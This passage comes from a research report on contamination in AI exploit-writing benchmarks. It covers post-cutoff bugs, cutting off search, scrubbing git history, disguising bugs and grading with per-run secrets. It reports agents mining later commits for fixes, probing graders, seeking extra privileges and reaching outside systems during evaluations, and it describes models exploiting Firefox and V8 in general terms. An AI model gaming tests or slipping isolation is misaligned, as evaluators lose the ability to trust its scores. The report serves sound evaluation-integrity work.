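Mythos Preview exploited 8 of 18 Firefox bugs and 18 of the 41 older V8 bugs in ExploitBench, or 44% of each. These matching rates don't show that ExploitBench's public write-ups made no difference, because the two tests aren't comparable. The Firefox test had no sandbox to escape, gave no credit for partial results and used another browser's engine. The samples are also small. If the 18 Firefox bugs were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 44% would run from about 25% to 66%.

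### GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that had not shipped

Epoch AI has tested a model even sooner after disclosure. Jaeho Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. From these it produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, which would have required a victim only to open a web page.

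The Russian technology site ixbt.com gives more detail in *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The agent received a particular Firefox version and access to the public code changes made after its release. It had to work out by itself which changes were security fixes, pick usable bugs and combine them until a web page could read a file on the user's computer. This worked on all six releases between 17 September and 26 October 2026 and took 12 to 48 hours each time. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

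Z.ai has not disclosed a training cutoff for GLM-5.3, but the dates make one almost unnecessary. The company announced the model on 14 August and planned to release the weights two weeks later, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If it kept to that plan, the weights were final about three weeks before the first of the six Firefox releases, and the bug fixes came later still, so no stage of training could have included them. This applies the release-date standard, which is stronger than a developer's statement about its data.

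There was also little else to find at that point, because a fix that has not yet shipped rarely has a write-up. Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla also holds back some regression tests until users have the update. Many of the bugs would therefore have been at "patch only" when the agent worked on them.

However, six out of six is not an n-day success rate. To escape the browser's sandbox, the agent rediscovered and used the same unpublished flaw each time, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Each attack was therefore partly a zero-day, and the result combines discovery with exploitation. Sharing that flaw also makes the six successes less independent than six separate bugs would be. And because the agent could choose among all the recent fixes, it needed only one usable bug per release. The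 result shows what an attacker could have done to Firefox users that autumn, but it is not comparable to a score such as 18 out of 41, where every bug the agent failed on counts against it.

### GPT-5.4 on a V8 bug from October 2025

ExploitGym includes bugs newer than the training cutoffs of at least some of the models it tests, though Wang and colleagues describe only one this way, a type confusion in one of V8's compilers. They state that ClusterFuzz reported it in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's knowledge cutoff. They don't give the cutoff date, but two of them work at OpenAI, so the statement is probably more than a guess.

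GPT-5.4 received a short description and a five-line PoC. The PoC caused a crash only in a debugging build of V8, where extra checks stop the program as soon as something is wrong. In the normal build it produced a harmless error message. The agent worked out what triggered the bug, wrote a new input that made the normal build misread memory, and built on that to achieve code execution.

ClusterFuzz reports start out closed, so October 2025 is a cautious date for disclosure, and the fix and its test became public no earlier. The model's release date does not rule out contamination. The tested version of GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, about five months after the report, so a late training stage could in principle have included the patch. Even then, the model would have gained little, because the supplied PoC already came from the patch's test, and an exploit for a bug with no visible effect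 in the normal build is unlikely to have been public.

GPT-5.4 reached code execution with standard defences off, including the V8 sandbox and ASLR, but no longer did so once Wang and colleagues switched them on. This case is also just one of 15 V8 successes, chosen because it illustrates the point well. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the other 14 bugs postdate the cutoff. The Chromium tracker already has the report dates, so they could easily have added a table splitting each model's V8 results at its cutoff.

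Choosing recent bugs also gives a model fewer chances to exploit a flaw it remembers instead of the assigned one. An old build contains flaws that developers have since fixed, and a model may know some of them. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility when they explain why they don't count exploits through other bugs. GPT-5.5 captured the hidden flag that proves code execution on 210 tasks, but on 90 of them it used a bug other than the assigned one. The flaws in a build from last month have had less time to become public.

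### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

A high score on bugs disclosed after a model's training cutoff shows that the model can exploit bugs, but it doesn't show how much memorization adds to the model's score on older bugs. Measuring that requires testing the same model on bugs from before and after its cutoff. The few published attempts are inconclusive.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 known vulnerabilities, mostly in web software. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them, including 9 of the 11 disclosed after its training cutoff. The targets were much easier than a browser engine or a kernel, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

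*SEC-bench* (2025), by Hwiwon Lee, Zhang and colleagues, compared models' scores at patching bugs in ordinary programs from before and after their training cutoffs. GPT-4o did 6.7% better on the newer bugs, while Anthropic's Haiku did 6.7% worse. If memorization had driven the scores, both models should have done worse on the newer bugs. The opposite results look more like chance, or a difference in which bugs each model can patch easily. Both models are also old, and writing a patch is a different skill from writing an exploit, so the result is weak evidence about Mythos Preview on V8.

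KEX-bench has only three CVEs from after the cutoff, and Jang and colleagues rightly declined to pool them into a result. Their best pairing solved a third of the tasks when it had no PoC. At that rate, an agent that doesn't rely on memory would fail on all three bugs about 30% of the time, so even a complete failure would be weak evidence that the score on the older bugs came from memorization.

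Even with a larger sample, scores on old and new bugs could differ for reasons other than contamination. Old bugs from programmes such as kernelCTF come with a proven exploit, but nobody has had time to show which new bugs are exploitable. Some of the 10 Firefox bugs that Mythos Preview failed to exploit may not allow code execution. A model with no memory of any bug could therefore still score lower on bugs disclosed after its cutoff.

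Defences also differ between older and newer builds. Wang and colleagues limited their V8 tasks to the period when the V8 sandbox was on by default, which removes the largest change but not the smaller ones. Running both groups with the defences off reduces the problem further but makes the test less realistic.

Other differences raise the score on fresh bugs and could hide memorization of the old ones. A new bug may be a close variant of an older one that has a public exploit, perhaps because the first fix was incomplete. A model that remembers the old exploit then only needs to adapt it. Date checks would miss this, so the builder should also search for earlier bugs in the same function and note any that have write-ups.

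AI has also changed which bugs developers fix. Mozilla says that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. If a tester built a fresh set from that release and ran Mythos Preview on it, many of the bugs would be ones the model had already found. Recording who or what found each bug would let the tester exclude these or count them separately.

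Testing an older model whose cutoff precedes both groups of bugs would partly control for all these differences. That model can't have memorized public material about either group, so if it also scores lower on the newer bugs, they are probably harder. Only the additional drop in the newer model's score would then point to memorization. But older models exploit so few hard targets that their scores can't drop much. Opus 4.6, for example, produced one exploit on the 18 Firefox bugs. The control would work better for PoCs, which weaker models produce often enough for a difference to show.

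### How many fresh bugs a comparison needs

Suppose a model exploits 45% of old bugs, close to Mythos Preview's rate on ExploitBench, and would exploit only 25% of equally hard bugs that it could not have read about. That would be a large effect, with nearly half of the successes depending on memorization. A tester wants to detect it with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing the difference if it is real, and to accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none. The standard approximation for the number of bugs in each group is:

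n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.45 − 0.25)² ≈ 86

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much chance affects each group's success rate, and the denominator is the square of the difference the tester wants to detect. The comparison therefore needs 86 old bugs and 86 fresh ones, each group more than twice the size of ExploitBench's whole set.

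Detecting a smaller effect takes far more bugs. If the true rate on fresh bugs were 35%, the same formula would give 373 bugs per group. Low success rates also require large samples. Mythos Preview exploited about 20% of ExploitGym's V8 bugs with the defences off. To detect that memorization accounted for half of those successes, a tester would need 197 bugs on each side of the cutoff, but ExploitGym has only 185 V8 bugs in total.

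A real effect would probably go undetected with the existing sets. A comparison of 41 old bugs with 18 fresh ones, even if the two groups were alike in every other way, would detect a fall from 45% to 25% only about one time in three. A finding of "no significant difference" from a test of that size would therefore offer almost no reassurance.

Because old bugs are easier to collect, a tester can make up for some missing fresh ones with a larger old group. In the example above, about 49 fresh bugs would be enough with 200 old ones. Even with unlimited old bugs, the tester would still need roughly 40 fresh ones.

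Extra runs on the same bugs are a poor substitute for more bugs. Xiao and colleagues gave three of their models 50 attempts at a PoC for each of 18 Firefox bugs, or 900 runs per model. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on 7 of the bugs. The extra runs show how reliable it is on these bugs. But when a model almost always succeeds on one bug and almost always fails on another, the result depends mainly on which 18 bugs are in the set.

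Collecting enough bugs of one kind that were disclosed after a model's cutoff takes time. Two months of Windows updates gave Anthropic 21, and at that pace 86 would take about eight months. By then developers will have released new models with later cutoffs, and many of the bugs will have been disclosed before those cutoffs. A tester could keep using the older models, for which the whole set remains valid, but the results would describe last year's systems. The many AI-found bugs in releases like Firefox 150 would shorten the wait, but only for testing models that did not find those bugs themselves.

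## Closing off web search and removing answers from the task files

Using bugs from after a model's training cutoff keeps their solutions out of its memory, but an agent with a search tool can still look up solutions published by the day of the run. One query could turn up a write-up published after the cutoff, such as Anthropic's account of its Firefox exploit, especially if the prompt includes the bug's identifier, as ExploitBench's does.

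Search can also find material about the benchmark itself. ExploitBench's transcripts and the unofficial set of complete answers are on Hugging Face, so an agent might come across a worked solution even to a bug that nobody has discussed elsewhere.

### Search-time contamination in question-answering tests

The clearest measurement of this problem comes from question-answering tests. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI studied the logs of search-based agents on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. On about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test with the correct answers on Hugging Face. Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%. Further experiments suggested that Hugging Face was not the only source of leaked answers.

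Spread over a whole test, that is less than half a percentage point. The effect on an n-day benchmark could be much larger, because searching for a bug's CVE number turns up nearly everything people have written about it, and an honest researcher would do that search first. On the other hand, an agent that finds an exploit write-up may still have hours of work left, unlike one that finds the answer to a quiz question. So although the 3% figure shows that agents do find leaked answers, it is a poor guide to how much search would raise an exploit score.

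*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) divides the problem into three levels, which also work for exploit tests:

- Metadata leakage means that the search results contain links with the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. For ExploitBench, this could be a link to its dataset.
- Question-context leakage means that the agent retrieves the material behind the question, such as the article that a question came from. For an n-day bug, this would be a tracker thread or a write-up.
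- Explicit answer leakage means that the agent retrieves the question together with its answer. The equivalent here is a finished exploit for the tested build.

The middle level is the hardest to judge for exploits because one write-up may explain only the cause of a bug, while another may describe every step of the attack. A tester can use the exposure levels to separate these cases.

### No network, an allowlist or a frozen library

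Cutting the network connection is the strictest choice and the easiest to check. The agent can't install anything during the run, so the builder has to supply every tool in advance. ExploitBench shows that this is feasible even for a browser engine. Its containers (self-contained software environments) include V8's source code, ready-made builds, compilers and debuggers, and take up about 80 GB each. Lee and Brumley also fixed the version of every package by date to make the environments reproducible, but this removes most of the reason for an agent to go online as well.

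An allowlist lets the agent reach a few named sites and blocks the rest. It takes less preparation, but the builder has to know what else those sites offer.

The third option is a frozen library, a saved set of documents that the agent searches with a local tool. The builder collects material such as manuals and general articles on the target software, then removes anything about the tested bugs. This option takes the most work because references to a bug can turn up in unexpected places. But it lets the agent look things up much as a human researcher would, and every model sees the same documents even if the live web changes between tests.

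Even in the strictest set-up, an agent that uses a hosted model needs one connection to send requests to the model through the provider's API. Isolation therefore has to cover both the machine where commands run and the tools that the provider offers through that connection.

### How four benchmarks handle search

| | ExploitGym | KEX-bench | ExploitBench | VEX-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network access from the test environment | Packages and V8 build tools only | None | Not stated | Web access |
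| Agent's built-in web search | Not stated | Off | No such tool in the main set-up; not stated for the Codex runs | On |
| Git history in the task files | Not stated | Not stated | Up to and including the fix | None |
| Patch | Withheld by default | Supplied | Supplied | Not supplied |

In ExploitGym, the agent's container can reach the other containers in the test, Ubuntu's package archive, the Python package archive PyPI, and the files needed to build V8. A proxy blocks everything else. Wang and colleagues restrict access for security and because an agent might use web search to game the test.

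The allowed sites could still leak the fix that ExploitGym withholds, because a package archive may carry a newer version of the target program that the agent can compare with the old one. This risk mainly affects the ordinary programs, such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, because Ubuntu distributes both. The leak would probably help the agent only modestly, since it already has a description of the bug and a PoC. A builder can avoid the leak by installing the packages beforehand or serving an older copy of the archive.

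A bigger gap is that a local proxy does not control searches that run on the model provider's servers. When the model requests a search, the provider runs it and returns the results inside the model's ordinary response. This traffic looks like any other exchange with the API, which the proxy has to allow. Wang and colleagues used every model through its official API but do not state whether provider-run search was off. The setting matters because Claude Code and Codex, which they used for six of their seven models, both have built-in search. For Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, the setting may also have depended on Anthropic, which ran those experiments itself.

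The proxy therefore blocks most lookups from inside the container, but it is unclear whether the agents could search some other way. Most models scored very low on the kernel tasks, which is mild evidence that they rarely did, since agents that routinely downloaded the public kernelCTF exploits should have done better.

Jang and colleagues closed both routes in KEX-bench. They switched off the coding agents' built-in shell, file editing and web search, so agents can act only through the benchmark's tools. Agents can still run commands, but only inside the test's virtual machines, which have no outside network access.

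Replacing an agent's own tools may change its score for reasons unrelated to contamination. Jang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two coding agents under matched conditions, and it succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts in Claude Code and 20 of 70 in OpenCode. A fair comparison of online and offline scores should therefore change only the search access.

Lee and Brumley do not describe a network policy for ExploitBench. In the main set-up, the model has six tools. None is a search tool, but one runs shell commands, so the model could look things up only if the container had a network connection. The extra runs used GPT-5.5 inside Codex, and Lee and Brumley do not mention Codex's search setting. Those runs include GPT-5.5's success on CVE-2024-2887.

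Web search is therefore a third possible explanation for that result, besides recall and skill. GPT-5.5 got almost as far in the main set-up without a search tool, so search isn't needed to explain most of the result. The transcripts of the public models are online, so anyone can check whether the agent searched.

*VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) makes web search part of the task. An agent is given a software project and the CVE number of a flaw in one of the project's outside components. The agent has to research the flaw and decide whether it affects the project, and if not, why. It does not write an exploit. Security experts labelled all 75 cases by hand, and Shi and colleagues argue that search is safe because those labels were not public.

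That argument was reasonable for the first runs, but the data are now on GitHub. If the data include the labels, an agent in a later run could find them. The argument also doesn't apply to exploit benchmarks, because a builder can keep labels secret but not exploits that someone else has already published.

### Git history

Git, which most software projects use to track changes, stores old and new versions of the code along with the developers' messages about each change. If a benchmark builder restores the vulnerable version of the files but leaves the later history in place, the agent can read the fix without a network connection.

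SWE-bench is a benchmark in which agents repair real bugs from open-source projects. *Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation* (2025), a report on the benchmark's GitHub page, documented agents that searched a project's history and found later commits with the fix for the bug they were working on. The maintainers responded by removing the later history from the test environments. These cases show that agents will use such a leak, but not how much it raised scores overall.

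The same leak does less harm in a benchmark that supplies the patch. ExploitBench's history ends with the fix, which the agent already has in its prompt. The agent doesn't see later commits, which might include a second attempt at the fix or more tests. Leftover history would do more harm in ExploitGym because the patch is supposed to be hidden. Wang and colleagues supply the full source code but do not mention removing its history.

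Shi and colleagues used the simplest approach and gave agents a single snapshot with no history. This also removes older commits, which can legitimately help a researcher understand why the code looks the way it does. A builder who wants to keep them can copy the history up to the chosen date into a new repository. Deleting the names of later branches is not enough, because the commits themselves may remain in storage.

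### Regression tests and trimmed exploits

Lee and Brumley left the regression tests in ExploitBench's task files because they thought it "cleaner" to use each commit in full. Using full commits means nobody has to decide case by case which parts give away too much. It also matches what an attacker sees when V8's developers publish a test with the fix.

The drawback is that the lower grades are less useful for comparing models. All nine models reached the patched code on at least 38 of the 41 bugs in the main set-up, so this grade barely distinguishes the weakest model from the strongest. Lee and Brumley call it uninformative on its own.

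The models still differ at the next tier, triggering the bug, where Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered 5 bugs and Mythos Preview triggered 37. If most of the supplied tests had triggered the bug under the grader's conditions, even a weak model could have copied them and scored well above 5. Some tests probably don't trigger the bug under those conditions. In the ExploitGym case with GPT-5.4, for example, the test crashed only a debugging build of V8, which ExploitBench does not use to grade crashes. But weak models may also have failed to try the tests, so Haiku's score doesn't show how much the tests reveal.

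A benchmark builder can measure how much the supplied tests give away by running each one through the grader without a model. The resulting grades form a baseline, and the agent should get credit only for going beyond it. ExploitBench's containers are public, so outsiders could do this for all 41 bugs. The baseline would be a minimum, because a test that fails as written might work after a small change.

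The alternative is to remove the tests, as Anthropic did for its Firefox bugs. Removing them makes the lower grades more informative, but makes the task less realistic when attackers would have the test.

PoCs can reveal more than how to trigger a bug. The minimal PoCs that Wang and colleagues made from kernelCTF exploits no longer carry out the full attack, but they may retain hints about how it worked. Jang and colleagues found that the PoCs in KEX-bench can reveal which objects to use, how to arrange memory or the order of steps. A reviewer who knows the original exploit should therefore compare it with the trimmed version and remove anything that the trigger doesn't need.

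### Checks before and after a run

Most leaks in the task files are easier to find before the run than in the transcripts afterwards. A reasonable check has four steps:

1. List every file the agent can read, including hidden folders and stored Git commits. Search them for the bug's identifiers, the fix and any text from known write-ups or exploits.
2. Run the supplied tests and PoCs through the grader without a model, and record which grades they earn.
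3. Try to reach both permitted and forbidden sites from every place where the agent can run commands. A virtual machine inside the test may have a different connection from the container around it.
4. Inspect the list of tools in the requests to the model's API. Then ask the model about something that appeared online only that day. A correct answer shows that search is on, while a wrong one is weaker evidence, since the model may simply not have searched.

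METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents had reached outside systems during an OpenAI cyber evaluation in July. Testers therefore have to check that isolation works, not just configure it.

After the run, the tester needs the tool log as well as the network log, because when traffic is encrypted, a proxy often records which site the agent contacted but not which page it read. The tool log records the agent's commands, queries and opened pages. Searches run on the provider's servers may appear only in the API responses, so the tester has to save those too.

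ExploitBench has an automatic audit that other benchmarks could copy. After the runs, a program searches the transcripts for eleven kinds of suspicious behaviour. Lee and Brumley report 21 serious findings in 615 runs of the main set-up. In 19 of them, the agent looked for information about the grader or tried to gain extra privileges, for example to install software. None of these attempts earned credit, but they suggest that agents will explore whatever a benchmark's builder leaves accessible.

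The audit has two limits as a check on contamination. None of the five integrity checks that Lee and Brumley describe covers outside lookups, so a builder would have to add one. The audit figures also seem to cover only a little over half of the runs, since nine models with three runs on each of 41 bugs make 1,107 runs.

If the logs show that an agent found an existing solution, the tester should close the leak and repeat the run. Dropping the affected bugs instead would distort the score, because bugs with easily found write-ups may differ in difficulty from the rest.

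### Why online runs deserve their own score

Real attackers can search the web, so a company that wants to know how quickly it must install a patch should care about what an agent can do with everything that is public. An offline score may understate that, but it is more useful for predicting how the agent would handle a bug that has no write-up. Averaging online and offline scores, or reporting an online score as an offline one, would make the result hard to use for either purpose.

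Both runs should use the same model, bugs and limits. The difference between their results then shows how much search helped, but not all of that help is contamination, because the agent may also have read manuals or general articles on exploitation. A third run with a frozen library can separate the two. If the library covers the general material well, the gain from the offline run to the library run comes from ordinary research, and most of the further gain in the open-web run comes from material about the tested bugs.

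Scores from tests with web access also need a test date, because a write-up published in June can make a model tested in July score higher than an equally capable model tested in May. If testers save the pages each agent opened, others can see what information it had, and the testers can sort successes by whether the agent had read a patch, an explanation or a finished exploit.

In an online run, the agent can search the web through a tool that runs on a separate machine and returns only text. The machine where the agent tests its exploits can then stay disconnected from the internet.

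For some questions, a tester can skip live search and give every agent the same public document. KEX-bench already does this with PoCs, and a builder could add a setting that supplies a write-up. This would show how much the document helps an agent, without the result depending on whether the agent found it.

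## Disguising known bugs so that the model cannot recognize them

Many good targets for an exploit benchmark are years old, and their write-ups may already be in a model's training data. Testers cannot remove those write-ups, but they can disguise a known bug by changing its identifiers, names or surrounding code, so that the model is less likely to connect it with something it read in training. If the score then drops by more than the added difficulty would explain, memory was probably contributing to the original score.

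### ExploitBench's instruction to ignore memory

ExploitBench does not disguise its bugs. Its prompt gives the model the bug's identifier, a short description and the patch. In Lee and Brumley's example command for starting a task in Codex, the container's name includes the CVE number, so the model sees it before opening any files. In the main set-up, they also tell the model to ignore any prior knowledge of the bug and not to describe or speculate about it before reading the patch and the source.

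This instruction may well improve the model's work, because models sometimes invent details about CVEs, and an agent that starts from an invented cause can waste many turns. But the instruction does not control for contamination, because it neither removes nor measures the influence of what the model remembers.

Models may also differ in how well they follow the instruction to ignore memory. Lee and Brumley report runs with mid-run prompts separately because some models comply with such prompts and others ignore them, which would mix instruction-following into the score. The same reasoning applies here. A tester could measure the effect by running some of the bugs with and without the instruction, and with and without the identifier. Lee and Brumley report no such comparison.

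### Five disguises, from weakest to strongest

| Disguise | Recall it blocks | Main cost | Check that the bug is still exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove CVE numbers, advisory text and other labels | Facts linked to the bug's name | Almost none | None, if the code stays the same |
| Rename functions and files | Facts linked to names in the code | Manuals no longer match the code | Rebuild, then run the PoC and a known exploit |
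| Rewrite code without changing its behaviour | Facts linked to the exact text of the code or patch | Harder reading; possible changes in memory layout and timing | The same, adjusting the exploit if necessary |
| Move the bug to another version or build | Exploit steps that depend on the original build | Porting work; newer defences may block the exploit | Port a known exploit |
| Plant an equivalent bug in different code | Nearly everything specific to the original bug | Expert work; the bug is no longer a real one | Write a new exploit and keep it private |

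Labels can also appear outside the prompt. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, point out that the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of over 80,000 small programs for testing security tools, has file names that reveal the type of vulnerability. *Beyond True or False* (2026) describes how to clean such programs by removing comments and markers that point to the flaw, renaming suggestive functions and replacing printed text that gives the answer away. In a browser or kernel benchmark, the builder would also have to clean commit messages and the names of regression tests.

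Removing labels does little to disguise a bug if its patch is distinctive. A model that has read about CVE-2024-0519, for example, might recognize its deletion-only fix without any label.

Renaming goes further, but a model may be able to undo it. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026), a study of how well models recover the original names in altered code, warns that a model may recognize the surrounding code and recall the original names from memory. Benchmark builders also have to keep some names. Renaming JavaScript's built-in functions or the kernel's system calls would break existing PoCs, and most of what the agent knows about the target would no longer apply.

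Rewriting the code raises a problem specific to memory-corruption bugs. A rewrite normally counts as behaviour-preserving if the program does the same thing whenever it works as intended, but an exploit depends on what happens after the program has gone wrong, including which data are adjacent in memory and how long an operation takes. Two versions of a kernel function can therefore be equivalent in ordinary use even though only one is exploitable.

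The builder therefore needs both a working exploit for the disguised build and a PoC that still separates the vulnerable version from the fixed one. For kernelCTF bugs, the builder can adapt the published exploit, so some of the most exposed bugs are among the easiest to check. For a syzbot bug with only a reproducer, nobody may know whether the original was exploitable, let alone the disguised version. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026), which covers general coding tasks, suggests a sensible rule for such cases. Its test generator discards every rewritten task that fails to run, gives the wrong result or changes the sequence of calls to the library under test.

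*PatchBench* (2026) moves known bugs to other versions of a project. It reverses the developer's patch to get a code change that reintroduces the flaw, and applies that change to the newest version that can take it. It then alters the code so that the original patch no longer fixes the flaw, because PatchBench asks agents to repair bugs and a model could otherwise reuse a patch it remembers. In an exploit benchmark, the published exploit should fail on the new build while an adapted one still works.

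Planting a new bug prevents the most recall because no write-up of it exists. The model can still use exploit techniques it remembers, as it should. However, the test no longer shows whether the model can exploit flaws that developers really made. If the task doesn't give the bug's location, a planted bug may also be too easy to find, because a model that knows the public source code well could notice the changed lines.

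### Experiments with disguised security tasks

There seems to be no published experiment in which an agent tries to exploit disguised browser or kernel bugs. The closest evidence comes from capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), security puzzles in which the solver recovers a hidden text called the flag.

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) took 16 challenges written in Python and generated 23 altered versions of each. They used reference solutions to confirm that the altered versions could still be solved. Thirteen model configurations, based on nine models, then tried every version five times.

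| Version of the challenge | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Names changed | 97.3% |
| Unused loops added | 88.5% |
| Unused loops, conditions and functions added, with comments | 64.0% |
| The same additions after changing the names | 55.7% |
| Output of an obfuscation tool | 28.4% |

Changing the names made almost no difference to the success rate. The models may not have been relying on names, or they may have recognized the challenges anyway, and we can't tell which from the success rate alone. The obfuscation tool, which also encrypts text and compresses the code, had by far the largest effect. The models' success rate with it was 28.4%, but even that overstates their ability, because three of the 16 challenges only require running the supplied script. If the models nearly always solved those three, their success rate on the other 13 was only about 12%.

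The flags stayed the same, so a model that remembered one could have submitted it no matter what the code looked like. The low success rate therefore shows that the models had rarely memorized the flags, though they may still have remembered how to solve the original challenges.

*Reveree* (2026) reports sizeable drops from much lighter changes. Its challenges involve reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. It retested each model on the challenges that model had solved, with either the name changed or the description paraphrased. On challenges from the NYU CTF set, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 7.7 percentage points in both conditions. Codex lost 18.8 points with changed names and 12.5 with paraphrased descriptions, and GPT-5 lost 30.0 and 25.0. The samples must have been small, since losing one challenge out of 13 gives a 7.7-point drop.

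The other set in the experiment came from picoCTF, a student competition. The changes had little effect there, even though models could recall picoCTF flags from the descriptions alone. Scores dropped more on the NYU challenges, where models showed minimal recall. A light disguise can evidently leave memorization intact and still lower scores for other reasons.

*AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh et al., 2026) disguised 50 flaws that competition organisers had planted in OpenTitan, an open-source chip design. A language model rewrote the code, and an automated prover checked that each circuit still behaved the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 then searched for the flaws. The disguise lowered their detection rate from 83.3% to 54.3% when they received a list of differences from the original design, and from 77.1% to 48.9% when they could retrieve related code and descriptions of common weaknesses.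 False alarms rose sharply, and the share of reported flaws that were real fell from over two-thirds to about 15% in both conditions.

Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models were comparing code instead of reasoning about security. That is likely for the models that received the differences, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The disguise deliberately adds harmless changes, so a list of differences contains more distractions even for a careful reader. The models also had access to reference material, so the drops are better evidence about lookup than about memory.

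Disguising code does not always lower scores. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li et al., 2025) applied 19 obfuscation techniques to code in four languages and tested 15 models. The models missed some vulnerabilities they had previously found, but also found some they had previously missed. On a set of 143 C programs, for example, DeepSeek-R1 identified the vulnerability in 29% of the originals, 24% of the versions with renaming, 35% of the versions without comments, and 5% of the versions that replaced ordinary code with instructions for a custom interpreter. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) also found that renaming misled some models, although it left the vulnerabilities unchanged.

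### Separating memory from added difficulty

The main objection to all these experiments is that a disguise can make a task harder even for a model with no memory of it. The CTF results support this objection. Honarvar and colleagues found that 97.9% of failures came from running out of the token budget (the limit on how much text the model could process) and only 1.1% from repeated wrong answers. With the combined additions, the agents had more code to search and made almost twice as many tool calls as on the originals.

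A larger budget would help, but it would not settle whether a model struggles because it no longer recognizes the bug or because the disguise added clutter. Both can create more work and lead to long, unfinished runs.

A partial answer is to choose changes that barely affect the difficulty. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) treats a drop in performance after minimal changes to general code-reasoning problems as a strong sign of memorization. But it is hard to know how much difficulty a change adds to a V8 exploit, where even a small shift in memory layout could matter.

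A better answer is to apply the same changes to bugs disclosed after the model's training cutoff. The model can't have memorized public solutions to those, so the drop in its score on them estimates how much harder the disguise alone makes the task. Any additional drop on the older bugs is then evidence of memorization. This works only if the changes make both groups harder by about the same amount, so the builder should match the bugs by type and component and use the same rewriting tool for both. If the model rarely solves the newer bugs even without a disguise, its score on them can't fall much, and the comparison will exaggerate memorization.

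The newer bugs also help the tester account for the model's familiarity with a project's code, which the tester may not want to remove. *CVE-Factory* (2026) examined why models did worse on tasks built from CVEs published after the models' release, and attributes the drop mainly to less familiarity with the software projects, not to missing memories of particular patches. Qwen3-Coder, for instance, needed 10.3 steps to make its first successful edit on the newer tasks, compared with 6.4 on the older ones. Knowing V8's code well also helps with the next V8 bug, so a disguise that makes the whole engine unfamiliar would understate what the model can do. If the old and new bugs come from the same engine, the disguise removes this advantage from both groups, though perhaps not equally.

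### A paired test with 40 bugs

A tester can give the model every bug in both forms, with a fresh session and the same limits each time. Suppose that 40 old bugs produce these invented results:

| | Solved disguised | Not solved disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Solved undisguised | 12 | 10 |
| Not solved undisguised | 3 | 15 |

The model solves 22 bugs undisguised and 15 disguised, so its score falls from 55% to 37.5%. The 27 bugs with the same result in both forms reveal nothing about the direction of the effect. What matters is how the other 13 split. If the disguise made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3, in either direction, is:

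p = 2 × (286 + 78 + 13 + 1) / 2¹³ = 756 / 8,192 ≈ 0.09

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get 10, 11, 12 or 13 heads in 13 tosses, and the factor of 2 accounts for equally uneven splits in the opposite direction. A drop of 17.5 points on 40 bugs is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level. If one bug had gone the other way, making the split 11 to 2, p would be about 0.02. The comparison needs more bugs because one bug can change whether the result is significant.

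If the tester had followed Reveree's design and retested only the 22 solved bugs, the test would have missed the three that the model solved only in disguise. The result would have been 10 losses out of 22, a 45-point drop, with no possible gains to offset it. Some of those losses would be due to chance, because an agent that solves a hard bug once may well fail on the next attempt. Running the undisguised bugs a second time would show how many results change by chance alone.

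With fewer than six changed results, the test cannot reach the 5% threshold even if they all change in the same direction. It would therefore be useless for GPT-5.5's code execution on ExploitBench, since the model succeeded on only one bug. The model's results inside the V8 sandbox would be a better choice, because it built primitives there on 13 bugs in the main set-up.

The paired test shows whether the disguise changed the results, but not why. To find out, the tester would repeat it on bugs disclosed after the cutoff. Suppose that, of 20 such bugs, the model solves four only when they are undisguised and one only when it is disguised. That is a net loss of three bugs, or 15 percentage points, compared with 17.5 on the old bugs. Almost all of the original drop would then be due to the disguise making the bugs harder to solve. The remaining 2.5 points might come from memory, but that difference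 is far too small to distinguish from chance with samples of this size.

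## Grading so that a copied exploit earns no credit

Testers can also leave a known bug undisguised and change what counts as success. If the grader generates new secrets for every run and checks whether the agent's code can read or change them, code copied unchanged from a published exploit should fail.

A loose test of success gives credit to invalid exploits even when nothing is copied. *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit* (2026) describes PoC-Gym, in which a language model writes PoCs for Java projects and each PoC has to produce a visible sign of success. PoCs that seemed to work were often invalid.

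### Secrets that change with every run

An exploit may contain values that are right for only one run, such as the address of an object in memory. If the grader moves the object, an exploit with the old address fails, while one that finds the address at runtime still works. The grader also has to check the result through a channel that the agent's code cannot write to directly, because otherwise the code could print the expected answer.

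The secret needs enough possible values that guessing is very unlikely to succeed. Suppose it has 500 and the agent may try 200 times, with a new secret each time. An agent that only guesses has a 1 − (499/500)²⁰⁰, or about 33%, chance of passing at least once. If the grader requires three correct answers in a row, each with a new secret, the chance falls to about 200/500³, or less than two in a million.

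### ExploitBench's three rounds

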